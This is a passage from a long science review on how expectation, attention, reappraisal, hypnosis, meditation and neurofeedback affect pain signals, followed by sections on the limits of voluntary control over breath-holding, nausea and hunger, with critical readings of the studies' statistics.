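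People who reported more relief also had larger decreases in the thalamus, the insula and several other areas that respond to pain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found a similar correlation with the NPS and explain why it is hard to tell from this whether a placebo weakens the incoming signal in those people, even if it does not in most. Suppose the patch of skin that gets the placebo cream happens to be less sensitive than the control patch in one participant. That person will report less pain and have a lower NPS score on the placebo patch even if the cream does nothing. Across many participants, these differences in sensitivity cancel out in the average, but they still produce a correlation between reported relief and the decrease in NPS score.

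Comparing heat with pressure avoids this problem, because the researchers applied them to different patches of skin. People who got more relief from heat pain also tended to get more from pressure pain, but their reductions in the NPS and SIIPS did not correlate across the two types of pain. If some people's brains do reliably reduce nociception in response to a placebo, this study could not identify them.

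### Suggestion alone, or with conditioning

Whether relief is suggested or conditioned matters here because experiencing relief might affect parts of the nervous system that words do not. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 409 people from 16 of the same 20 studies. Five studies used suggestion alone and eleven added conditioning.

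Suggestion alone lowered pain by 9.2 points out of 100, and suggestion with conditioning lowered it by 12.2. The standardised effect, measured by Hedges' *g* (a version of *d* corrected for small samples), doubled from 0.37 to 0.74. It grew proportionally more than the raw effect because responses to suggestion alone varied much more from person to person, and greater variation makes a standardised effect smaller. Spisak and colleagues suggest that people given only verbal suggestions rely on their own histories and assumptions, while conditioning gives everyone a similar experience.

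The gap also shrank, to 1.34 points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 2.93), when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, differences between studies and how much pain people felt with the control treatment. Conditioning probably adds something, but these data are also compatible with it adding nothing. Even a three-point gap would be smaller than the improvement patients usually consider worthwhile.

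The brain results suggest that conditioning acts earlier in pain processing. Only the studies with conditioning showed clear decreases in activity in the primary somatosensory cortex and the middle and rear insula. In those studies, people with a larger drop in the NPS also tended to report more relief, with a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for suggestion alone. Both correlations are weak, and the stronger one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in relief. The evidence that they differ is also weak. The paper reports *p* = 0.034 from a test it describes as two-tailed, which allows for a difference in either direction. But the test statistic of −1.83 gives 0.034 only in a one-tailed test, and the two-tailed value is about 0.07.

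Another reason for caution is that a preliminary comparison of the two methods by Zunhammer and colleagues found no significant difference in brain activity after correcting for the number of locations examined. The later analysis used a different way of making studies comparable and excluded those that had tested the placebo and control treatments on different people. Participants were not randomly assigned to one method or the other across the 16 studies, so other differences between laboratories could also have contributed.

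Conditioning may still make placebo relief more durable. Spisak and colleagues cite an experiment in which, after several days of conditioning, relief persisted even when participants knew the treatment was a placebo and no longer expected it to work. If this result holds, part of placebo analgesia does not depend on currently believing that the treatment works.

### Evidence from the spinal cord

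The experiment with the two creams and 15 men tested whether a placebo acts in the dorsal horn. The researchers scanned the men's necks during the test and had usable data from 13. Painful heat produced its strongest response in the dorsal horn on the same side as the heated arm, at the level where nerves from that patch of forearm enter the spinal cord. The response there was smaller with the placebo cream than with the control cream.

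This is the most direct human evidence that expectation can weaken a pain signal as it enters the spinal cord, but it is statistically fragile. The result, *p* = 0.046, comes from a one-tailed test on 13 people, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.09. The cord is also hard to scan. *Harnessing the power of endogenous pain control mechanisms for novel therapeutics* lists the main obstacles as the cord's small size, distortions in the magnetic field, and movement from heartbeat and breathing, and notes that such studies are still relatively rare. Eippert and colleagues corrected for heartbeat and breathing but could not tell which cells in the dorsal horn had become less active. They also had no painless stimulus for comparison, so the cream might have reduced responses to touch as well.

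*How Negative Experience Influences the Brain* describes an experiment that supports the finding by testing the opposite expectation. Researchers told volunteers that an inactive cream contained capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and reinforced the claim by conditioning. The volunteers reported more pain from heat on the treated skin, and the response in the dorsal horn was larger, in much the same place as the normal response to heat pain.

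The naloxone experiment also points to the descending system. In the saline group, the placebo increased activity in the PAG and the RVM, and strengthened coordination between the PAG and the front of the anterior cingulate cortex. People with stronger coordination tended to report more relief. Naloxone reduced the increases in activity and abolished the increase in coordination. One would expect these results if the cortex were acting through the brainstem to inhibit the dorsal horn. However, Eippert and colleagues did not scan the spinal cord in this experiment. Opioids also act in the cortex itself, so relief could depend on them without the incoming signal becoming weaker.

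### Sweating and pain ratings

A painful stimulus makes people sweat slightly, which increases the skin's electrical conductance. This response is automatic, so it offers another check on pain ratings. In *Placebo Effect on Pain‐Related Autonomic Responses in a State of Experimentally‐Induced Sensitization*, Allmendinger, Utz and colleagues (2026) used repeated heat to make volunteers' forearms more sensitive, then pricked the skin nearby. Nineteen people received a moisturiser they believed would relieve pain and a few secretly gentler pinpricks. Twenty others knew it was only a moisturiser.

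In the placebo group, pain ratings fell by 21% and the sweating response by 37%, while neither changed much in the control group. People with larger drops in pain ratings did not reliably have larger drops in sweating (correlation 0.23, *p* = 0.35). Allmendinger and colleagues take this to mean that expectation affects the two responses through partly different processes. That may be right, but with only 19 people, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

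The experimenter also knew who was in which group, and the placebo group already had lower ratings and less sweating before anyone applied the cream. The researchers had mentioned the pain-relieving cream at the start of the session, so expecting relief may have been enough to start the effect. In any case, reduced sweating does not show where the effect occurs, because it could result from a weaker signal from the spinal cord or from the brain finding the same signal less threatening.

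### Warnings may reach further than treatments

*Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain* (Necka, Akintola and colleagues, 2025) tested two different expectations in the same 40 people: that a cream would work and that the next stimulus would be mild. For the second, participants learned that one sound meant mild heat was coming and another meant strong heat. They then sometimes received the same medium heat after either sound. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated it 4.3 after the strong-heat sound and 2.9 after the mild-heat sound. The NPS also changed, so a learned prediction can alter the brain's response to a fixed painful stimulus even on this measure. But the change in the NPS did not statistically account for the change in ratings, which suggests that most of the effect on ratings had another source.

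The placebo cream had no effect on the NPS in this study. This is weak evidence that expecting relief leaves the NPS unchanged, because the cream did not relieve pain on average either: 21 people reported less pain with it and 19 reported more. Participants still largely believed in the cream. They had expected relief of 7.2 out of 10 after conditioning, and they rated its effectiveness at 5.6 at the end.

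### Why the results conflict

Conditioning may be necessary for an effect on the incoming signal, but it is evidently not always sufficient. Spisak and colleagues point out that the evidence for opioid release, descending control and changes in the spinal cord all comes from studies that used conditioning. The Colorado study used it too, but the NPS did not fall. Differences in the amount of conditioning might help explain the conflict. The volunteers in the naloxone experiment had two days of conditioning, and the men in the spinal experiment had all taken part in another placebo study about seven months earlier.

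Small samples probably explain more. When a study has 13 participants, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so the significant results that appear in journals tend to exaggerate the true effect. Eippert told Live Science (*How Fake Treatments Reduce Real Pain*) that imaging studies often had 10 to 20 subjects and that the placebo effect is robust enough for such numbers. This is a fair defence of the effect on pain ratings, but the effect on the spinal cord was much less certain, even in his own data.

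The large studies could also have missed a reduction in the pain signal. The pain in the Colorado study was mild, with most ratings below "moderate", and the researchers stimulated the fingers, where the skin lacks one type of fast pain fibre. They also assumed a standard time course for the brain's response, but in the naloxone experiment most of the decreases in pain-related areas appeared only in the second half of a 20-second burn. A brief or late reduction might be hard to see in an average over the whole stimulus.

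Even with these limits, a large effect at the spinal cord is hard to argue for. If the dorsal horn passes on a weaker signal, every later stage receives less, as it does when the heat is lower. The NPS responded to differences of a degree or less in the same people, so it should have registered a spinal reduction big enough to explain their relief, unless something else in the brain offset that reduction.

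Species and type of pain may explain the contrast with animals. The rats had nerve injuries and had learned from a real painkiller, whereas the human volunteers were healthy, felt brief pain and learned from secretly lowered heat. The difference in training does not fully explain the contrast, because the mice in the two-chamber experiment learned from a cooler floor without any drug, and their relief still required opioids. Metko, in *How Do Pain Pathways Drive the Placebo Effect?*, describes newer work in which Livrizzi and colleagues adapted a human conditioning procedure for mice and found connections from the cortex to the brainstem that control opioid release there. In animals, researchers can switch off a circuit and measure the loss of relief. They mostly cannot do this with human scans, but they can measure how much the whole signal changes, and in healthy people it changes little.

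### How much of the relief could come from a weaker signal?

The Colorado figures put a rough upper limit on how much the cream weakened the incoming signal. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the NPS during heat runs from a reduction of 0.10 to an increase of 0.04, and one degree of heat changed the NPS by about 0.25. If spinal suppression affects the NPS in the same way as a cooler probe, the cream weakened the average person's signal by no more than a drop of about 0.4°C would have, and the best estimate is closer to 0.1°C. Ratings fell as much as they would have for a drop of 0.9°C. So less than half of the relief from heat pain, and probably much less, came from a weaker signal, and the rest arose later, mainly in how the brain evaluated the pain. For pressure, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.8 kg/cm² for the signal, while ratings fell by the equivalent of about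 2.4 kg/cm².

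## Can people turn pain down on purpose?

The volunteers with the placebo cream believed that the cream was relieving their pain. People can also try to reduce pain deliberately, by concentrating on something else, by imagining the sensation as something milder, or with techniques such as hypnosis and meditation. These methods appear to act at different stages. The evidence for an effect in the spinal cord is strongest for concentrating on a task, but this gives only slight relief.

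### Concentrating on a task

Oliva, Hartley-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneous brain, brainstem, and spinal cord pharmacological-fMRI*, scanned 39 healthy people who tried to spot the number 5 in a rapid stream of characters while a probe on the left forearm delivered either harmless warmth or heat they had earlier rated at about six out of ten. In the easy version of the task, a new character usually appeared every 192 milliseconds. In the hard version, the researchers matched the speed to each person's ability, and the typical interval was 48 milliseconds. Each person took a different capsule on each of three days: a placebo, the opioid blocker naltrexone, or reboxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was given on which day.

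On the placebo day, ratings of the painful heat averaged 40.4 out of 100 during the easy task and 37.5 during the hard one, a small but fairly consistent drop of 7%. Reboxetine left the effect intact (35.6 against 31.9). With naltrexone, the ratings were 38.3 and 37.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Naltrexone did not change how hot the probe needed to be or how fast people could do the task, so it seems to have blocked the relief itself. However, the main tests compared the two tasks within each day, which is weaker evidence than directly comparing the relief between days.

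In the spinal cord, a patch of the left dorsal horn at the level where nerves from that part of the forearm enter responded more to heat than to warmth. Its activity rose and fell with the pain ratings. This activity was lower during the hard task on the placebo and reboxetine days, but not on the naltrexone day. However, the size of the drop did not differ significantly between the three days, so the scans alone do not establish that naltrexone blocked it. A second, slightly deeper patch was most active when painful heat coincided with the hard task. Oliva and colleagues suggest that it contains local neurons that hold back the pain signal, much as gate control theory predicted.

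Activity in the RVM and the spinal cord also became more closely linked when people did the hard task during painful heat. Naltrexone weakened this link and the one between the anterior cingulate cortex and the PAG. Reboxetine also weakened the link between the cingulate and the PAG, but people still got relief, so the connection from the RVM to the spinal cord looks more important.

### What happens in the first 22 milliseconds

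Functional MRI blurs together several seconds of activity, so it cannot show whether attention weakens a signal on arrival or only after the brain has responded to it. Gabrieli, Somervail and colleagues (2025) used a much faster method in *Electrical Spinal Imaging*. They placed 63 electrodes on the backs of 13 healthy people and stimulated a nerve at the wrist with nearly five electrical pulses a second. In some blocks, the participants counted missing pulses, which kept their attention on the wrist. In others, they held eight letters in memory.

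Each pulse produced three responses in the spinal cord. The first, after about 9 milliseconds, was the signal entering through the nerve roots. The second, at about 13 milliseconds, came from dorsal horn neurons reacting to it. The third, at about 22 milliseconds, lasted longer and spread to segments above and below. A similar late wave in animals disappears after researchers cut the cord, so Gabrieli and colleagues interpret the third response as the effect of signals coming back down from the brain.

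Only the third response changed with attention, and it was larger when people were memorising letters. Attention therefore seems to act in the spinal cord through a loop. The first signal passes the first synapse at its usual strength, and the brain's influence arrives about 9 milliseconds later. Of the five stages, this is gating at entry, although it begins just after the first signal has got in. This delay would hardly matter for a burn that lasts several seconds.

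The pulses excited touch fibres, however, not pain fibres. Signals in pain fibres are slower and take 35 to 45 milliseconds to reach the cord from the wrist, so a descending response at 22 milliseconds could already be in place when they arrive. Melzack and Wall proposed such an arrangement in 1965. The experiment did not test it, and a larger late wave does not by itself show that anything became weaker. With 13 participants, the researchers could also have missed a small effect on the two earlier responses.

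### Imagining the pain as something else

Reappraisal is changing how you interpret a sensation rather than diverting your attention from it. Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, applied heat between 44.3 and 49.3°C to the forearms of 33 healthy people. In one run, the participants tried to reduce the pain by imagining the heat as "pleasantly warm, like a blanket on a cold day". In another, they tried to increase it by picturing their skin sizzling against glowing metal. They had no practice beforehand.

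Trying to reduce the pain lowered ratings by about as much as cooling the probe by 0.6°C would have, and trying to increase it raised them by a similar amount. The NPS, the brain-scan pattern that tracks stimulus strength, rose with temperature but was practically the same under both instructions. That estimate is imprecise, however, and a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests the NPS could have changed by as much as it would with a temperature change of about a third of a degree, which is around half of the change in ratings.

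The ratings instead tracked activity in a pathway between the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that contributes to judgements of value. The accumbens was more active when people tried to reduce their pain. Higher accumbens activity was associated with higher prefrontal activity, which was associated with lower pain ratings. The accumbens did not respond to temperature. This fits a change in how the brain evaluates the incoming signal, with the signal itself largely intact.

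As with the placebo creams, participants' wish to please the experimenters could explain the ratings. Woo and colleagues reply that the same pathway predicts which patients with back pain develop chronic pain, and affects pain behaviour in animals. These findings are a good reason to think the pathway matters for pain, but they do not rule out compliance in this experiment, where the instructions made the desired answer obvious.

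Mental effort may also explain part of the effect. In *The dynamics of pain reappraisal*, the brain's response to pain fell when people tried to reduce it and almost as much when they tried to increase it, perhaps because both tasks distracted them. Distraction cannot fully explain Woo's results, since ratings went up when people tried to raise them.

### Hypnosis

A hypnosis session usually combines relaxation and focused attention with suggestions, for example that a glove is keeping the hand from feeling pain. In *The effectiveness of hypnosis for pain relief*, Thompson, Terhune and colleagues pooled 85 laboratory trials with 3,632 healthy participants. On average, hypnosis lowered pain from 5.5 to 4.0 out of ten. The effect depended heavily on whether the hypnotist directly suggested pain relief and on the participant's suggestibility, which researchers measure by counting how many standard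 suggestions a person responds to.

| Suggestibility | Pain reduction with a direct suggestion of relief | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| High | 42% | 25% |
| Medium | 29% | 12% |
| Low | 17% | 0.5% |

Small trials with disappointing results seem to be missing from the literature, but adjusting for their absence reduced the average effect only slightly. A bigger problem is that most trials compared hypnosis with no treatment, so people knew when they were being treated, and highly suggestible people may be especially ready to report what a hypnotist has suggested. Hypnosis also led people to tolerate more intense heat, cold or pressure, or to endure it for longer. This makes it less likely that they reported less pain merely to be polite, though tolerance depends partly on will.

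The results for patients are weaker. *A Systematic Review of Hypnosis for Clinical Pain Relief* (Yim and Derbyshire, 2026) pooled 57 trials with 4,572 patients and found that hypnosis reduced pain by 0.33 standard deviations compared with waiting lists, usual care or placebo treatments, which is less than one point out of ten. In 14 trials, hypnosis did not clearly outperform relaxation. *Adjunctive use of hypnosis for clinical pain* found that adding hypnosis to usual care for chronic pain helped, but not in trials whose control groups received equal time and attention.

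The two sets of results are compatible if a minority of people respond strongly. Yim and Derbyshire left out trials that had selected patients for high or low responsiveness, and 79% of the trials they included did not report suggestibility. An average across unselected patients could hide a large benefit for a few of them.

### Meditation

Mindfulness meditation involves attending to present experience, often the breath, without judging it. Like hypnosis, it comes with strong expectations of benefit, so the neuroscientist Fadel Zeidan and his colleagues compared it directly with placebo treatments. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* describes how they randomly assigned healthy people to one of four programmes, each with four 20-minute sessions. One group learned mindfulness meditation, and another went through conditioning with a placebo cream. A third practised a sham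 meditation that resembled the real one in posture, setting and expectations, and a fourth listened to a book.

Among the 75 participants, meditation reduced pain intensity by 27% and unpleasantness by 44%, compared with 11% and 13% for the placebo cream. According to *Meditation as an Adjunct to the Management of Acute Pain*, relief after brief training is accompanied by more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate and anterior insula, and less in the thalamus. The brain scans show only that these changes occur together, but if the cortex reduces activity in the thalamus, beginners would be gating pain signals where the thalamus relays them to the cortex.

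Experiments with opioid blockers have produced conflicting results. *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* (Lopes, Sampaio and Tavares, 2024) reviews a trial of 39 men and 39 women in which meditation reduced heat pain whether people received the opioid blocker naloxone or saline. This implied that relief from meditation, unlike relief from Oliva's task, did not need the body's own opioids. *Self-regulated analgesia in males but not females is mediated by endogenous opioids* (Dean, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) then combined two trials in which people received both naloxone and saline. The study's data record, *sex differences and pain*, lists 47 men and 51 women, 39 of them healthy and 59 with chronic back pain. Naloxone reversed the relief in men but not in women.

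The earlier trial could have missed a difference between the sexes if its researchers looked only at the average. The difference could also be a chance finding, since splitting the sample by sex leaves two small groups. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* describes another experiment that complicates these results, in which naloxone increased the pain relief in experienced meditators.

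Other researchers have had trouble showing that meditation works better than a convincing sham. Lopes and colleagues summarise two trials by Davies's group. In the first, with 93 people, neither mindfulness nor a sham version reduced pain compared with no training, although mindfulness made the heat less unpleasant than the sham did. The two kinds of training increased pain tolerance equally. In the second, with 153 people, the researchers told some participants that their genuine training was a sham, and others that their sham training was genuine. Those who believed they had learned mindfulness tolerated more heat, whichever training they had received. Davies's participants practised with recordings, mostly at home, so their training may have been weaker than Zeidan's. Even so, some of the relief from a short meditation course is probably placebo analgesia.

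### Watching one's own brain

In feedback training, a person lies in a scanner, watches a display of the activity in one part of their brain, and tries mental strategies to raise or lower it. In 2005, deCharms and colleagues made the first claim that this could control pain. According to *Neurofeedback for Pain Management*, they gave eight healthy people a single session of feedback from the rostral anterior cingulate cortex. Four control groups, totaling 28 people, had similar training without valid feedback. Some watched another person's brain activity, or activity from a different part of their own brain. Eight patients with chronic pain also received the real feedback, while four other patients learned to control bodily responses instead.

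*fMRI Brain-Computer Interface* reports that healthy people's pain from heat changed when they deliberately raised or lowered the targeted brain activity, while the control groups showed no such effect. Patients with ongoing pain reported that it decreased. The controls were impressive for 2005, but the central result came from eight people.

Few researchers followed it up. By 2020, *Neurofeedback for Pain Management* found only five studies of pain that used this kind of feedback, two of them with patients. In *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia*, Guan, Ma and colleagues (2015) ran a double-blind trial with sham feedback for people with lasting nerve pain after shingles. They again reported an effect on pain, but the sample was very small. In *Comparison of anterior cingulate vs. insular cortex as targets for real-time fMRI*, Emmert, Breimhorst and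 colleagues (2014) gave 14 people feedback from the cingulate and 14 from the insula. Because both groups received an active treatment, comparing them cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of expecting it to work.

*Cortical networks underlying successful control of nociceptive processing using real-time fMRI* provides the clearest evidence against the early claim. Its participants learned to raise and lower activity in the cingulate and insula, which respond to pain, during painful stimulation, but their pain ratings did not change. How well they controlled the activity was also not significantly related to how much pain they reported.

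### Practice, differences between people, and severe pain

People can do some of this without practice, since Woo's participants shifted their ratings the first time they tried. It is unclear how much training adds. *Adjunctive use of hypnosis for clinical pain* found no consistent link between the number of hypnosis sessions and the amount of relief, and eight or more sessions worked no better than fewer. In a randomised trial reported in *Neurobiological Aspects of Mindfulness in Pain Autoregulation* (Esch, Winkler and colleagues, 2017), meditation training did not raise pain tolerance.

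Very long practice may be different. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* describes a comparison between 14 novices and 14 expert meditators, who had each practised for more than 10,000 hours. The experts found painful heat just as intense as the novices did, but less unpleasant. During the heat, parts of the insula and cingulate cortex that respond to important events were more active in the experts. Before it began, areas associated with anxiety were less active in the experts, especially those with more lifetime practice. The experts seem to mind the signal less without blocking it. But they chose to meditate, and people who bear discomfort easily may be more likely to persist, so the differences may not be due to practice alone.

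People differ widely in how much they can reduce pain. In *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, suggestions of relief lowered the average pain rating only from 46 to 40, but more suggestible people had larger reductions, with a correlation of 0.56. Thompson's group cites some evidence that practice can increase suggestibility. In *Active pain coping is associated with the response in real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, Emmert, Breimhorst and colleagues (2016) found that people's response to feedback training was also related to how actively they normally cope with pain.

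Deliberate control can still work when pain is strong. Above 48°C, where Woo's participants called 95% of the stimuli painful, reappraisal still had about four-fifths of its overall effect on ratings. *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception* lists a study in which experienced Zen meditators needed an average of 49.9°C to reach a pain level of six or seven out of ten, compared with 47.9°C for other people. But laboratory heat is brief, and participants know it will not injure them. Oliva's team never went above 50°C, for safety, and excluded five volunteers who found mild heat too painful.

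Hospital trials include more severe pain, and their results are inconsistent. Yim and Derbyshire cite reports of women giving birth with minimal pain under hypnosis alone, but three childbirth trials in their review had mixed results. Average pain out of ten was 5.6 with hypnosis against 6.0 with usual care in the first trial, and 6.7 against 7.2 in the second. In the third, women who had learned hypnosis reported significantly more pain, 5.5 against 3.4. For patients with burns, one trial found 4.2 with hypnosis against 6.6 without it, and another found 5.0 against 5.3. More than half of the trials in the review did not report whether patients had abstained from medication, so differences in painkillers may explain some of this variation.

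## How far can the will override breathlessness, hunger and nausea?

Experiments with safe levels of heat rarely show where deliberate control of pain fails. Most people can find the limit of their control over breathing in about a minute by holding their breath. The urge to breathe grows until they have to give in, usually well before they are in danger. Hunger has no such limit, and people have starved themselves to death. Nausea lies in between, since people can tolerate it for a while but can rarely stop themselves vomiting once it starts.

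### The two phases of a breath-hold

A person who holds her breath feels no urge to breathe at first, although the oxygen in her blood is falling and the carbon dioxide is rising. Then her diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, contracts involuntarily, but no air moves because her throat is closed. In *The application of breath-holding in sports*, Elia and Lemaître (2025) explain that this first involuntary breathing movement marks the start of the "struggle phase". The movements become stronger and more frequent, and how long she lasts now depends as much on her tolerance as on her blood gases. Researchers call the moment when she breathes again the breakpoint.

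According to Hubbard, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Respiratory system responses to a maximal apnoea*, each phase takes up roughly half of a maximal hold. The first involuntary movement comes when the pressure of carbon dioxide in the arteries reaches about 48 mmHg (about 40 is normal). By the end, the diaphragm is pulling about as hard as it does when someone breathes 100 litres of air a minute during exercise. Beginners seldom get that far. In *Prior oxygenation, but not chemoreflex responsiveness, determines breath‐hold duration during voluntary apnea*, Bruce, Vanden Berg and colleagues (2021) timed 16 untrained people, who lasted 54 seconds on average, and noted that untrained people usually start breathing again when they feel the unfamiliar contraction.

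The brainstem's breathing rhythm continues while a person holds their breath. The heart normally speeds up a little with each breath in, mainly because of this rhythm rather than the movement of the lungs. In *What happens to the central respiratory rhythm during breath-holding?*, Parkes describes how his team gave people oxygen beforehand, which lengthened their holds to about four minutes. The variation in heart rate continued from the start of the hold and quickened as carbon dioxide rose. The person evidently blocks the rhythm only somewhere between the brainstem and the breathing muscles. Of the five stages, breath-holding therefore interferes with action and leaves the drive to breathe intact.

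### Why people breathe before they pass out

Normal adults seem unable to hold their breath until they lose consciousness, as Parkes (2005) reports in *Breath-holding and its breakpoint*. Five people who started with full lungs resumed breathing when their oxygen fell from about 100 to 62 mmHg and their carbon dioxide rose from about 40 to 54 mmHg. Adults pass out when oxygen drops below about 27 mmHg or carbon dioxide reaches 90 to 120 mmHg, so these people stopped well before either threshold. The few reports of blackouts mostly involve thin air, low-oxygen gas or severe overbreathing beforehand.

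Parkes regards the breath that ends a breath-hold as usually involuntary, which would mean that a reflex ends the hold, rather than discomfort the person could choose to endure. *Large Lung Volumes Delay the Onset of the Physiological Breaking Point* (McCulloch, Gebhart and Schroer, 2021) instead describes the person as ending the hold voluntarily once she can no longer continue. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the hold ends with a breath either way.

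Distraction and practice postpone the breakpoint without removing it. Parkes cites experiments in which distractions such as squeezing a ball or doing mental arithmetic lengthened breath-holds by 13 to 19%. In another, six people lasted 37% longer over six successive tries. The spleen releases stored red blood cells after a few holds, but this raises haemoglobin by only 3 to 8 grams per litre, according to Elia and Lemaître, compared with a normal level of about 140. So most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as getting used to the discomfort or trying harder. Extra oxygen makes a bigger difference than distraction or practice. In Bruce's experiment, five breaths of it raised the average hold from 54 seconds to 90.

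### When the alarm and the danger come apart

Researchers have not found a fixed level of oxygen or carbon dioxide at which people stop holding their breath. People who first breathe pure oxygen still reach a breakpoint while their lungs contain far more oxygen than normal. McCulloch and colleagues found no consistent level of carbon dioxide at which holds ended.

In 1954, Fowler showed that the urge to breathe can ease while the blood gases get worse. Parkes describes how eight people held their breath for as long as they could, then took eight breaths of a gas containing 8% oxygen and 7.5% carbon dioxide. Ordinary air contains 21% oxygen and almost no carbon dioxide, so this gas could not restore their blood to normal. Yet they could immediately hold their breath again for 20 seconds, and they did so a third time after eight more breaths of the gas.

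| | Carbon dioxide at the end of the hold | Blood oxygen saturation, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| First hold | 47 mmHg | 3% lower |
| Second hold | 51 mmHg | 10% lower |
| Third hold | 52 mmHg | 12% lower |

The carbon dioxide figures come from only three people, but other researchers later confirmed the main result in 24 people. The amount of gas inhaled doesn't seem to matter. Even trying to breathe in against a closed airway allows another breath-hold, so the attempt itself must relieve something.

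Campbell's experiments in the late 1960s suggested that the relief involves the breathing muscles. His team paralysed two conscious volunteers with curare, ventilated them and left one arm working so that they could signal. The researchers then switched off the ventilator and waited for a signal to restart it. The volunteers lasted at least three times as long as in their normal breath-holds, and the researchers ended the test after about four minutes. Carbon dioxide reached as much as 72 mmHg, but the volunteers later reported no feeling of suffocation.

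Gandevia's team tried a similar experiment with three people in 1993 and got a different result. Paralysis made no difference to how long they lasted (78 seconds against 79), and they felt severely breathless. Parkes suggests that the tubes in their windpipes added to their discomfort. He also mentions an experiment by Banzett's team in which paralysed people on a ventilator felt hungry for air when their carbon dioxide rose, so breathlessness evidently does not require the muscles to contract.

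Other researchers numbed only the nerves to the diaphragm, and three people's breath-holds roughly doubled. Numbing the vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves, which carry signals from the chest and neck, roughly tripled the breath-holds of three more people and eased their distress. None of them could hold their breath indefinitely. These results suggest that signals from the body, as well as blood gases, contribute to the urge to breathe, but each experiment had only a few volunteers, and those in Campbell's and Gandevia's experiments knew what might happen.

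In *So what does cause the breakpoint of breath-holding?*, Parkes proposes that people hold the chest still by keeping the diaphragm slightly tense. The tension would restrict the diaphragm's blood supply, and chemical sensors in the muscle would then produce the urge to breathe. A brief attempt to breathe would let the blood back in, which would explain Fowler's result. Parkes calls the idea largely speculative. Hubbard and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, because divers' breathing muscles are barely active, if at all, during the easy phase.

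The chemical sensors still matter a great deal. Parkes describes five people who were apparently unable to sense carbon dioxide or low oxygen because of a congenital condition. They held their breath almost twice as long as matched controls, and the researchers had to tell four of the five to breathe. Healthy people can also get into danger without warning. In a 1920s experiment, researchers secretly switched volunteers to pure nitrogen and timed how long they took to come close to passing out, with blue skin, wide pupils and a mask-like expression. People don't typically show these signs at the breakpoint of a breath-hold. The volunteers were still moving their chests and breathing out carbon dioxide, which probably prevented the usual warning.

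### What trained divers change

In 2024, the record for holding one's breath while floating still was 11 minutes 35 seconds, and the record after breathing pure oxygen was more than 24 minutes. Willpower accounts for only part of this. According to Hubbard and colleagues, elite divers can usually exhale about 1.8 litres more air than other people, and some use the throat to pump extra air into their lungs. They also start with carbon dioxide at around 30 mmHg, so it takes longer to reach the level that triggers involuntary movements.

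Elite divers' carbon dioxide rises to as much as 60 mmHg by the end of a breath-hold, not far above the 54 mmHg at which ordinary people stop. But their oxygen can fall to 20 mmHg, below the level at which most adults pass out. In *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance assessment of acute cardiovascular effects of voluntary apnoea*, five of 17 elite divers had previously blacked out from lack of oxygen. Not all diving blackouts result from resisting the urge to breathe for too long, since some happen on the way up, when falling water pressure suddenly lowers the oxygen in the lungs. Still, whatever forces an ordinary person to breathe does not reliably protect a trained diver from blacking out.

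Training seems to affect both the signal and the response to it. Elia and Lemaître link years of breath-holding to a weaker breathing response to carbon dioxide, although people who start with a weak response may be more likely to take up the sport. Divers still feel the struggle phase. *Assessment of respiratory effort with EMG extracted from ECG recordings* reports that elite breath-holders often say they stop because of severe muscular discomfort.

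Less specialised training seems to make less difference. McCulloch and colleagues compared breath-holding in seven underwater hockey players and nine untrained people, all with their faces in water. The players lasted 50 seconds and the others 42. But the researchers asked everyone to stop after feeling the urge to breathe, so the test measured when the urge arrived more than how long people could resist it. If practice mainly improved tolerance, the test would miss most of the benefit.

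### Expecting to feel less breathless or less sick

Expectation might also weaken these signals without any effort of will, as it does with pain. In three of five studies reviewed in *Placebo and Nocebo Effects Across Symptoms* (Wolters, Peerdeman and Evers, 2019), people with asthma reported less breathlessness after an inactive treatment. The other two studies had not first made breathing difficult, so there may have been little breathlessness to relieve. Lung function did not improve in any study that measured it, although one other study found that the airways had become less reactive.

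Learning seems to increase breathlessness more easily than it reduces it. People reported feeling worse in all eight experiments that conditioned them to expect breathlessness, and bodily measures changed in five. But Wolters and colleagues found no experiments that had used conditioning to reduce breathlessness, so the comparison is not a fair one. *Breathlessness in a virtual world* describes one of the stronger demonstrations, in which a harmless smell previously paired with breathlessness later caused it on its own. In the paper's own experiment, cyclists felt more breathless on steeper virtual hills, regardless of how hard they were pedalling.

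Suggestion alone reduced reported nausea in three of the six experiments that measured it, and conditioning did so in six of seven. One combination of the two also helped people endure a nauseating task for longer. The stomach's electrical rhythm rarely changed. In *Placebo effects on nausea and motion sickness are resistant to experimentally-induced stress*, 80 women watched a virtual rotating drum that made them feel sick. A placebo treatment reduced their nausea and made their stomach rhythm more normal. Among women who were put under stress first, the placebo relieved nausea just as well but did not improve the rhythm. The researchers suspect that stress made the stomach measurement unreliable. If it didn't, people can feel less sick without any change in this rhythm. Either way, the rhythm could be a result of nausea as well as a cause, so measuring it cannot show at which stage the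 relief arises.

### Resisting hunger

In 1981, ten prisoners on hunger strike in Northern Ireland died after refusing food for 46 to 73 days, and no reflex made them eat. People with anorexia nervosa can also restrict their food until they are dangerously ill. In both cases people go without food their bodies need, but this does not mean that the brain has weakened the hunger signal. A hunger striker may be ravenous and still refuse to eat for the sake of a cause. Someone with anorexia may feel hungry but be more afraid of gaining weight, or may feel less hunger. Starvation also alters hormones and the brain, so a weak hunger signal in someone already ill could result from not eating.

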